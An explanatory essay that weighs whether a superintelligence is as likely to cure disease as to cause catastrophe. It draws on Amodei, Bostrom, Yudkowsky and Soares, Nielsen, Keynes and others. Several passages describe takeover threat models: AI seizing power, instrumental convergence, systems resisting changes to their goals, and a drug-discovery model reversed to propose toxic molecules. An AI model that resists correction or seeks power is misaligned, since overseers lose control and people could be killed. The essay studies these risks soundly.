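# Is a superintelligence as likely to help as to harm? Symmetry between the arguments for benefit and for catastrophe

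## What does it mean to call the arguments symmetric?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Several companies hope to build one, and people have argued for decades about what would happen if one were built. Some expect it to cure most diseases and lengthen human life. Others expect an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Many people take a position between these two. They think a machine able to do one could just as well do the other, and since nobody knows which it would do, the hope and the fear cancel out.

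Both forecasts have come from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told prospective investors in a video that cancer and several other diseases would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*). Two months earlier, on September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) printed his post with replies from two people who still worked there. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.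 Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport paraphrased the employees' words as a warning that AI could kill billions of people, but they had written that it could kill everyone.

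The posts state beliefs without giving arguments for them, and VandeHei and Allen concede that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many readers took Hubinger's reply for a blunder, or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The marketing theory fits Coxon badly, because he had just quit. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to arrive gradually and turn out safe, also warned that "most people could die" as he took up a safety post at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

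The percentages also need careful reading. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% risk of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Amodei, who expects AI to bring cures, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These two forecasts are compatible, but he does not treat the outcomes as equally likely.

### Four claims in one

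The thought that hope and fear cancel out runs together four claims:

- Power: great benefit and catastrophe require the same degree of power.
- Probability: benefit and catastrophe are about equally likely.
- Proof: people who predict benefit and people who predict catastrophe owe equal support for what they predict.
- Stakes: the benefit would matter as much as the catastrophe.

Amodei relies on the power claim. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that AI could do, and *The Adolescence of Technology* is about its dangers. The second essay repeats the first's definition of "powerful AI" unchanged. This system is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

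Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest to making the probability claim. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, though he disclaims any precision. He uses the number to express that several of the most basic debates about AI safety remain open and that he does not expect anyone to resolve them in time. Irving weighs death against survival, and people could survive without getting a cure for anything. But the probability claim depends on the same inference he makes, from unresolved debates to a probability of about 50%.

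Newport gives an example of symmetry in proof by raising the same objection to both arguments. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that the large language models of Anthropic and OpenAI are many innovations away from it. If he is right, the case for the extinction that the companies' employees fear and the case for the "imagined utopia" that he accuses the companies of chasing both fail for lack of evidence that a superintelligence can be built.

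The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that lives are at stake whether or not superintelligence is built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book against building it *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom replies that one could "equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most such deaths. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. The comparison has deaths on both sides partly because Bostrom chooses, in this paper, to count only people who already exist.

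### Why the claims come apart

It is easy to accept one of these claims and suppose that the others come with it. They don't.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, distinguishes two claims, one about power and one about probability, that he thinks Bostrom's earlier work conflates. The first is that if a superintelligence formed the goal of wiping out humanity, people could probably do little to stop it. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. Agar accepts the first and rejects the second, because he expects engineers to correct bad goals while the machines are still clumsy. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, credits a superintelligence with much the same power but concludes that, with anything like today's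 methods, the expected outcome of building one is human extinction. Both works reject even odds, in opposite directions, and since they agree about power, their disagreement must come from something else.

Probability and stakes come apart by simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of the benefit and *G* its value, and let *q* be the chance of the catastrophe and *L* the loss it would bring. On the usual way of weighing risks, the expected value of building the system is

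*pG* − *qL*

Leaving out intermediate outcomes, let *p* be the probability of the benefit and *G* the size of the gain, and let *q* be the probability of the catastrophe and *L* the size of the loss. The expected gain and expected loss cancel only when *pG* = *qL*. If the two outcomes are equally likely but the loss is ten times the gain, the expected loss is ten times the expected gain. If the benefit is nine times as likely as the catastrophe and the loss is nine times the gain, the expected gain and loss cancel exactly, though neither the probabilities nor the stakes are equal.

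People who put the odds near even still tend to favor one course of action over another. Irving treats the outcome as a coin flip and calls for pausing AI development now. Bostrom, by contrast, finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people now alive. Neither conclusion depends on the odds and the stakes being equal, and neither man says that they are.

Power and proof matter only as reasons for choosing one value of *p* or *q* over another, because neither appears in the formula.

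The claim that both arguments should meet the same standard of proof is perhaps the most tempting one to misuse. Two predictions can be held to the same standard without both meeting it, just as a drug regulator can apply one set of rules and still reject some drugs. Amodei wants people to discuss the risks of AI as carefully as its benefits. He objects that the most pessimistic argument, that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power, is "a vague conceptual argument" mistaken for definitive proof. It is fair to demand more than a vague argument for a forecast of doom, and equally fair to demand it for a forecast that cancer will be gone in ten years.

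Newport's objection is lopsided in another way, because it treats benefit and harm alike only when the predictions are grand. He credits AI systems that are not language models with prize-winning work on proteins, and he expects more useful tools to come. Even if superintelligence is a fantasy, his argument leaves room for some medical benefit, but not for the extinction that the Anthropic employees fear.

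One could also argue that because both sides tell plausible stories and neither has proved anything, the chance of catastrophe must be somewhere in the middle. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this argument to an imaginary reader in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on their book's website, and reply with an analogy. Someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One could write equal numbers of stories in which this does and doesn't happen, but that would not make the prediction 50% likely. This seems right as a point about counting stories, but it is less clear whether it helps the pessimists. Eight purple whales is obviously a narrow target. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good future for people is a narrow target too, but their opponents dispute this.

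### What a coffee robot wants

Definitions of superintelligence describe a system's abilities but don't specify what it would use them for. Bostrom's older definition, which *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) quotes, requires an intellect far beyond human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bensinger and colleagues list economic, scientific and military capacities. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the same complaint about AI companies, saying in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that everybody is working on more intelligence and hardly anybody on making these systems care about people.

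We need some vocabulary for goals to discuss what a system would do, and we can introduce it with the example of a household robot. Agar describes a test, which others credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and works out how to make coffee. It has to identify the machine, understand the buttons and find the coffee in the cabinet.

The robot is an optimiser, a system that chooses actions according to how well they achieve some goal. An ordinary coffee maker with a timer is not an optimiser, because it turns on its heater at seven o'clock whether or not anyone has filled it with water. The robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is a cup of hot coffee on the table. Finding the right cabinet is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues only because doing so helps it make the coffee.

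A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Machine-learning researchers call it a reward function when they use such numbers to train a system. Suppose a robot's utility function assigns 10 to hot coffee, 4 to lukewarm coffee and 0 to no coffee. If searching the kitchen gives an 80% chance of hot coffee and otherwise nothing, it has an expected value of 8. Fetching a cup from the corner shop has a value of 4, because the coffee will certainly be lukewarm by the time it arrives. The robot therefore searches the kitchen. Saying that it "wants" hot coffee means only that it chooses between options by their expected value, whether or not it feels anything.

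Now suppose the cat is asleep on the kitchen floor. The owner wants coffee but also wants the cat unhurt, and would have said so if the matter had come up. The robot's utility function doesn't include the cat. If the shortest route to the cabinet goes over the cat, the robot takes it and does perfectly according to that function. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers, or people in general, want. Here the robot's goal matches the owner's wish for coffee but leaves out the wish to keep the cat unhurt.

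When a household robot goes wrong, its owner notices and has someone fix the program. Agar expects people to correct more capable systems in much the same way, one small step at a time. He is answering the view that a superintelligence would resist such changes to its goals, much as people resist brainwashing.

A single utility function is a simplification, and real AI models may not fit it well. Amodei objects that theories of AI danger tend to assume a machine devoted to one narrow goal, whereas the models his company trains inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. The vocabulary of utility functions is still useful for stating the dispute, including Amodei's objection.

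### Benevolent, hostile or indifferent

A system powerful enough to matter might be benevolent and want people's good, hostile and want their harm, or indifferent to what happens to them. A benevolent coffee robot gives weight to its owner's health, so it won't pour a sixth cup if the doctor has forbidden it. A hostile one prefers outcomes in which its owner is scalded. An indifferent robot's utility function doesn't include its owner, who affects its choices only by helping or hindering the coffee-making.

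Greater intelligence may not be enough to make a system benevolent. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Symmetry would look natural if benevolence and hostility were the only possibilities, but much of the dispute is about indifference, and people disagree even about whether to count it as a good or a bad outcome. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying, includes the argument that only a small subset of possible AIs are strictly malevolent, so humanity might get a neutral or beneficial one by pure luck. Neutral AIs count as good outcomes in this argument. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) instead locates the danger in indifference rather than malevolence. Agar quotes a well-known line from Yudkowsky that makes a similar point, that "the AI does not hate you, nor does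 it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. Agar compares this to someone spraying insecticide on the ants on a kitchen bench, who probably does not hate ants.

Suppose, for illustration, that of every hundred superintelligences people might build, one would be benevolent, one hostile and ninety-eight indifferent. Benevolence and hostility are equally likely, but the outcome depends almost entirely on how the indifferent systems behave. Ninety-nine of the hundred are survivable if indifferent systems leave people alone, but ninety-nine are fatal if they destroy whatever is in their way. Those who expect the fatal version appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that some goals, such as surviving and gaining resources, help achieve most final goals, so even a system with no interest in people would compete with them.

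Nobody knows the real proportions, and hostility may account for more than one case in a hundred. Amodei points out that AI models learn from a great deal of science fiction in which machines rebel, and he thinks a model could learn to behave the same way.

Obedient systems are hard to place in the scheme. One possibility Amodei considers is an AI that simply follows instructions, like a country of mercenaries. It has no concern for anyone's good. It would look for a cancer drug if a hospital asked, and it would help a terrorist just as diligently.

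## Does the power to cure disease imply the power to cause catastrophe?

An obedient AI could serve a hospital or a terrorist because both jobs require much the same abilities. People often argue from this that it is inconsistent to expect AI to cure most diseases within a decade while believing it will be too limited to be dangerous. They reason that such an AI would have to out-think the world's biologists, run laboratories and work for long stretches without supervision, and that a system capable of all this could also do great harm.

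These two conclusions are the same claim. If everything that can end disease can also cause a catastrophe, then anything that can't cause a catastrophe can't end disease. It doesn't follow that everything that can cause a catastrophe can end disease. Every surgeon can cut someone with a knife, but most people who can do that couldn't remove an appendix.

Let *c* be the lowest level of capability at which an AI could end most diseases within a decade, and let *d* be the lowest level at which it could cause an existential catastrophe. The consistency argument depends only on *d* ≤ *c*. The stronger claim that benefit and catastrophe require the same degree of power depends on *d* = *c*. If *d* is lower than *c*, some systems could cause a catastrophe without being able to end most diseases.

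### Two essays about the same machine

Amodei accepts the consistency argument, at least implicitly, since his hopeful essay and his worried one define powerful AI in the same words. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that such a system could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries, made about once a year, that are often new ways to measure or alter living things. He thinks many more talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as fast. He stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and gets them done, not a tool for analyzing data.

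In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks how a national security adviser should assess a new country of 50 million such geniuses. He answers that the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to try.

Skeptics often object that software has no body, and Amodei's reply is nearly the same in both essays. In one, the virtual biologist controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run. In the other, the dangerous country of AIs takes control of self-driving cars and other existing robots, designs better ones, or gets people to act for it. Amodei seems right to treat the two cases alike, because if the lack of a body would stop an AI from seizing power, it would also make it hard for the AI to run a laboratory.

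But the shared definition doesn't show that *c* and *d* are equal. Amodei stipulates a very capable system and asks what it could do. Such a system could be able to both cure disease and cause catastrophe even if one required much less capability than the other.

In her 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that the hopes and fears about AI both rest on the belief that people may be able to build minds that can do all that humans do and much more. She was answering someone who had objected to a moratorium on AI on behalf of the terminally ill, and she took the objection seriously. If AI could do everything that human scientists do, she argued, the world could go from tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers to hundreds of millions. Someone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such an AI. Piper still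 wanted to slow down because she thought the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe was too high, but she disagreed with allies who asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys.

Piper's estimate counts researchers, but medicine may be short of something else. Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, reports that Piper was skeptical about using AI in cancer research. Her reason was that language models are good at tasks whose results someone can verify, and curing cancer involves many tasks whose results nobody can verify. Her skepticism is compatible with her 2023 essay if language models fall short of the minds she described there. Demsas poses the consistency argument as a question, asking whether we would even want to live alongside an AI powerful enough to cure cancer.

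### Power, whoever directs it

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further than Piper. He thinks people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would escape human control. He thinks the amount of power it confers matters most, whether people or machines use it.

Nielsen argues that people have good reason to want systems that uncover deep truths about nature, because such truths are enormously useful. But useful truths lie close to dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern molecular biology, new materials and semiconductors, and it also helped to produce nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks nobody could have had those benefits without the weapons. A developer can train a system not to reveal dangerous knowledge, but other developers will build systems without such limits, or remove them. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist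 about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can ever separate them.

Nielsen makes a good case that the same knowledge can lead to both benefit and harm. It is less clear that dangerous knowledge alone gives someone dangerous power. He mentions that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a simple nuclear bomb was possible, and that Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen suggests this may be because the nuclear material is hard to get.

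So his argument depends on whether there are any "recipes for ruin", his name for cheap and simple technologies that could do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today. He expects people to discover some eventually, and sooner with superintelligence, but he presents this as an opinion and says he won't argue for it in detail. Someone who doesn't share that opinion can accept everything he says about quantum mechanics and still doubt that a superintelligence would enable anyone to end the world.

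### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Existing AI already shows how closely a medical tool can resemble a harmful one. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, agreed to speak about misuse at an arms-control conference in Switzerland. Its software proposed molecules and penalized those it predicted to be toxic. To prepare for the talk, the researchers reversed this one function so that the software rewarded toxicity.

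Within hours, the model had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) presented the exercise as a wake-up call and admitted that they had never thought about misuse in decades of using computers to improve health.

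*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, uses the word "symmetry" to describe how drug-design software will search for harmful molecules as readily as for helpful ones. It adds that the researchers showed how easy it is to redirect the search. They did not show that the molecules would be as toxic as the software predicted.

Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agrees that the software is easy to repurpose for designing weapons, and says that just about anyone in the field already knew it. But he thinks a chemical weapon designed by AI is very unlikely to pose more than a theoretical threat. The models can't reliably predict whether anyone could make a given molecule at a reasonable cost. A weapon also has to meet practical requirements besides toxicity, and existing weapons are lethal enough that attackers have little reason to want new ones.

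Much of this applies to medicine too. Von Csefalvay points out that many promising drugs turn out to be too hard to make in quantity, or fail when doctors test them in patients. So the experiment is good evidence of symmetry in design, but it leaves open whether the two kinds of design are equally hard to turn into something that works.

### Why destruction may take less

A cancer treatment has to kill the tumor and spare the patient, so bleach is not a cure even though it kills tumor cells in a dish. To end a disease, a treatment also has to work in nearly everyone who has it. Its makers need volunteers for trials, approval from regulators, factories that can produce it and doctors who will prescribe it. Some of this takes time no matter how intelligent the AI is. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that a trial testing whether patients stay in remission for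 five years takes at least five years.

An attacker avoids most of the obstacles to developing a cure. Nobody has to approve an attack, side effects don't matter, and the attacker often learns quickly whether it has worked. History also suggests that causing catastrophe is easier than curing disease. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the United States used it to destroy two cities less than seven years later. Medical researchers have worked on cancer for much longer and still can't cure most patients whose disease has spread.

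There is also a difference in how often each side has to succeed. Cancer alone is more than 200 diseases, so ending disease means succeeding hundreds of times, while one catastrophe is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 90% chance of curing each of ten diseases. If the attempts are independent, its chance of curing all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Now suppose that there are ten independent ways to cause a catastrophe, and that each has only a 10% chance of working if someone tries it. If someone tries all ten, the chance that at least one works is

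1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Each attempt at a cure is nine times as likely to succeed as an attempt at catastrophe, but a complete set of cures is still less likely than a catastrophe.

This arithmetic slightly undervalues partial success in medicine. An AI that cured nine of the ten diseases would have failed by the standard above, but it would still have done more good than anyone in the history of medicine. Partial success counts for much less when the aim is extinction. A plague that killed half of humanity would be the worst event ever recorded, but it would leave about four billion people alive. Nielsen replies that the survivors would be appallingly vulnerable to war and failing infrastructure. That is true, but those further disasters would also have to happen for humanity to go extinct. A permanent seizure of power would also count as an existential catastrophe, but whoever took power would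 have to keep it.

Permission also helps those developing cures. A company with a promising drug needs many people to cooperate, and they usually do. Amodei notes in the 2024 essay that new medical treatments have an unusually good record of reaching the people who need them, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. An attacker has to work in secret, and governments will try to stop any attacker they discover.

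Killing a very large number of people seems to take less capability than ending disease. The case is weaker for an existential catastrophe, which is what *d* measures.

### If defenders have AI too

Defenders would also have powerful AI. Nielsen calls this the skeptics' best reply. People have mostly let innovation go ahead and dealt with problems as they arose, and he thinks this has worked thousands of times for every failure like leaded petrol. AI could help people deal with new problems too, for instance by speeding up vaccine development.

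Nielsen expects the strategy to keep working for a while. He worries that capabilities could jump before institutions have time to adapt, and even experts can miss such a jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against, because "there is no intrinsic requirement for symmetry" between attack and defense. The order in which technologies arrive can matter too, since a missile shield does far more good if it exists before several countries have missiles.

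Amodei's answer varies by field. He has some hope for computer security, where he thinks defense could keep up with attack if people invest in it. He is less hopeful about biology, because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is also wary of relying on good AI systems to restrain bad ones, because companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems could all fail together.

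Good defenses raise *d*, since a system needs more capability to overcome them. If defenses improved quickly enough, *d* could rise above *c*, and an AI could then end disease without being able to cause a catastrophe. The consistency argument rules this out only if defenses don't improve that quickly, so it depends on an empirical claim about technology.

### Cures from narrow tools

A system can be superhuman at one task and useless at everything else, so capability is not the single quantity we have treated it as so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and in 2021 the company released its predictions for almost every protein in the human body. People don't worry that such a narrow system will take over the world.

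Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the strongest pessimists about superintelligence, accept that it would have the power both to cure disease and to cause catastrophe. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky grants that a smarter-than-human AI could get us to cures for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of aging far faster. But he and Soares think it would kill everyone, so they recommend ordinary medical research with more use of narrow AI.

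The physician Emilia Javorsky makes a similar recommendation in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology. She says that narrow tools, together with reforms to the medical system, would bring the benefits without the systemic risks of superintelligence. This is plausible for the risk that an AI seizes power, but less so for misuse. She praises software that predicts whether a new drug will be toxic, which is the kind of software the 2022 experiment misused. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* raises the same concern about newer models trained on biological data, because a model that helps design treatments for a virus could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

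Narrow tools may also be slower. Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a decade assumes an AI that does nearly everything biologists do, which AlphaFold does not. Someone can therefore expect AI to improve medicine a good deal while denying that it will ever be powerful enough to take over. That denial is much harder to maintain if they also promise the end of disease in ten years by Amodei's route.

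### Two positions put to the test

Newport, who doubts that anyone can build a superintelligence, thinks existing AI can still do damage. His main example is a hacking test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newport compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping that one avoids crashing. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His view is consistent because he grants AI moderate power and predicts moderate benefits and moderate harms.

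Newport's position has a different weakness. He infers that catastrophe is far off because superintelligence is, which doesn't follow if a catastrophe takes less than superintelligence. For the biological weapons risk that Amodei describes, a model only has to be able to guide an untrained person through a long and difficult process. Amodei reports that in mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Newport would need a separate argument that such help doesn't matter much, perhaps one like von Csefalvay's. The same problem arises if we start from doubts about the benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) concludes that we lack sufficient reason to think a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close. Even if this is correct, a system able to cause major problems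 could be closer.

Javorsky and the podcast's host, Tristan Harris, look more vulnerable to the charge of inconsistency. They spend most of the episode arguing that superintelligence would not cure cancer, then warn in the closing minutes that it could be uncontrollable, with Javorsky listing extinction among the risks. These claims seem to conflict, because a machine too weak to cure cancer would presumably also be too weak to end humanity.

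Javorsky and Harris don't think the system would be too weak. Javorsky argues that medicine is short of good data, patients for trials and sensible incentives, and that more intelligence won't supply them. A system would need none of these to disable a power grid. As long as *d* is lower than *c*, she and Harris can consistently doubt the cures and fear the catastrophe.

Javorsky says that biology has no first principles from which an AI could work out what will happen in a human body. If so, a superintelligence would also find it hard to predict what a new biological weapon would do. Her doubts about AI in biology should therefore lower her estimate of some dangers too. Such weapons still wouldn't be safe to ignore, because a weapon, unlike a cure, can be crude.

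The episode's title also claims more than Javorsky's argument supports. She gives good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer quickly, or that building one is the best use of the money. But Harris describes a system more powerful than all of humanity's intelligence combined. If it could overpower every government on Earth, it could presumably also get hospitals to share their data, pay for neglected trials and wait for the results, though it might not choose to.

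## If we knew nothing about its goal, would good and bad outcomes be equally likely?

How a superintelligence would use its power depends on its final goal. Many people think that if nobody can tell in advance what that goal will be, the only fair estimate is that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Logan Zoellner's post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* puts the chance of doom at 2% to 20%, and one commenter replies that this is too low. The commenter argues that no species has ever designed something smarter than itself, so there are no past cases to go on, and therefore starts from about .5 "for sheer lack of evidence either way".

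The blogger Scott Alexander defends the general rule in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that nobody can foresee what AI will do and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander replies that having no idea what will happen is no reason to expect things to be fine. If we are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", he thinks we should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number needs a specific argument for it. He puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%.

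Alexander and the commenter both rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favors one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule this name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and showed that it leads to contradictions. One of his examples resembles the bloxors. An earlier economist, William Stanley Jevons, had given a probability of one half to the statement that "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given one half to the statement that the coefficient is a perfect cube.

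### Dividing up the future

Keynes's simplest example is a book whose color we don't know. We have no reason to think it is red rather than not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2. But the book can't be more than one of these colors, and the three probabilities add up to 3/2.

His next example is a man who lives in France, Ireland or Great Britain, when we know nothing about their sizes. The probability that he lives in France depends on how we list the options. It is 1/3 if we list the three separately, and 1/2 if we list Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles.

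We can do the same with the future. If we divide it into good and bad, each gets 50%. But we could also divide it more finely. People might flourish, free of most diseases. Machines might have replaced them, a dictator might be using a superintelligence to rule forever, or a few people might survive as something like zoo animals. If we list twenty such worlds and only the first is good, the chance of a good future falls to 5%. An optimist could then split the good world into three, with people living in villages, in cities or on other planets. The chance would go back up, though nobody would have learned anything about AI.

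Alexander makes fun of this kind of list by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or might want to buy some uranium and leave. By the list's reasoning, if we can think of a hundred endings and only one of them kills everyone, the chance of dying is 1%. Alexander objects that the endings on such a list need not be equally specific or equally likely. He is right, but his objection also counts against a default of 50%, because "good" and "bad" need not be equally specific or equally likely either.

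People also give the 50% figure for different definitions of catastrophe. The commenter on Zoellner's post counts permanent dystopias as doom, while Irving gives about the same probability to AI killing everyone, which excludes them. Irving bases his figure on unresolved debates, not on a rule about ignorance, and he and the commenter don't have to agree. But if ignorance alone justified 50% under both definitions, the chance of a permanent dystopia with survivors would have to be zero.

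Estimating the risk from historical base rates has the same problem. Alexander notes that people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and that none of them killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. He also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these estimates requires an argument about whether a superintelligence is more like an invention or a species.

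### What complete ignorance looks like

Keynes tried to rescue the principle by limiting it to alternatives that we can't split into smaller ones of the same kind. Good and bad futures fail this test, since we have just split both. For quantities that vary continuously, Keynes proposed cutting the range into a finite number of pieces and treating those as indivisible, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* notes that he left it unclear who decides how many pieces there are.

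In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher John Norton (2008) uses an old puzzle to argue that there is no single right way to divide up the possibilities. A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the chance that there is more water than wine is 2/3, because ratios above 1 take up two thirds of the range. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, so the same reasoning gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine than water. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid we mention first, so we have no grounds for preferring one of them.

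Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. We can assign equal probabilities only when we know enough to tell which way of dividing up the possibilities is right, as we do with the six faces of a die. The logician George Boole, whom Keynes quotes, reached a similar view in the nineteenth century. He thought that our expectation of an event we know nothing about should be written as 0/0, which has no definite value, rather than 1/2.

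If Norton and Boole are right, someone who knew nothing about a superintelligence's goal could not assign probabilities to good and bad outcomes. Alexander would answer that people who can't prove something either way still need a best guess. That seems right too, but they have to base the guess on something they know.

Keynes kept a stricter version of the principle of indifference, which treats alternatives as equally likely only if our relevant evidence bears on each in the same way. Suppose we are drawing balls from an urn and have no reason to expect black rather than white. If we then learn that the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and we are drawing with a magnet, we can no longer treat the colors as equally likely. We have similar evidence about AI, because companies are trying to train their systems to be helpful. How well that training works is a separate question, but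 the fact that they are trying is enough to stop us from applying the principle as if they were choosing systems blindly.

### Eight purple whales

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the other side of the debate, also reject fifty-fifty odds. They argue that we can't predict the future by weighing hopeful stories against frightening ones "like marbles on a scale", and they illustrate why with the example of a prediction of exactly eight purple whales.

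They explain that the whale prediction is so specific that it won't come true "unless the dominant forces steering the world are trying to achieve it". They think the same is true of the prediction that a future with a superintelligence will be good for people. Every hopeful story follows one narrow path, and the future could leave that path in many ways.

The example works because of what we know about whales, not because we are ignorant about them. We know what color they are and that there are far more than eight of them, and we know of nobody who is trying to change either fact. An outcome isn't unlikely just because it is narrow. Very few of the ways to arrange the atoms in a cup of hot coffee would produce a cup of hot coffee, but people make coffee every morning because they want it and know how to make it.

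So Yudkowsky and Soares need a second premise, that people can't steer a superintelligence toward the narrow target. They write that current methods give people very little ability to pick what future the AIs steer toward. This is a claim about how engineers build AI, and we can't establish it with the whale example. If it's true, the hopeful stories are unlikely to come true, however many there are. Otherwise, a good future could be quite likely even if it's as narrow a target as the coffee.

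They add that even someone who can't get beyond a fifty-fifty estimate has ample reason to support an aggressive international response. They object that people who reach that estimate by comparing stories of good and bad outcomes haven't engaged with the arguments on either side.

### Ten things that have to go right

A more careful pessimist might list what a good future requires. Researchers have to work out how to give a system a good goal, the company that gets there first has to use their method, nobody can steal the system and remove its safeguards, and so on. Suppose there are ten such conditions, and since we know nothing about any of them, we give each an even chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

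(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

The chance of a good future was 50% when we treated good and bad futures as equally likely, but it falls to a tenth of a percent when we instead treat each condition for a good future as equally likely to be met or not.

Most of the fall in probability comes from assuming that the conditions are independent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on whether governments take the danger seriously, so that either all of them hold or none do. Each still has an even chance, but the chance that all ten hold is 1/2.

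The truth is probably less tidy than either of these. Suppose there is an even chance that the people in charge are competent. If they are, each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17%

Keynes discusses a closely related puzzle about an urn of black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Say there are ten balls. If every arrangement of colors is equally likely, the chance that all ten are white is 1/1,024. If every number of white balls from zero to ten is equally likely, the chance is 1/11. Keynes prefers the first answer because the second ignores the fact that many more arrangements have five white balls than ten.

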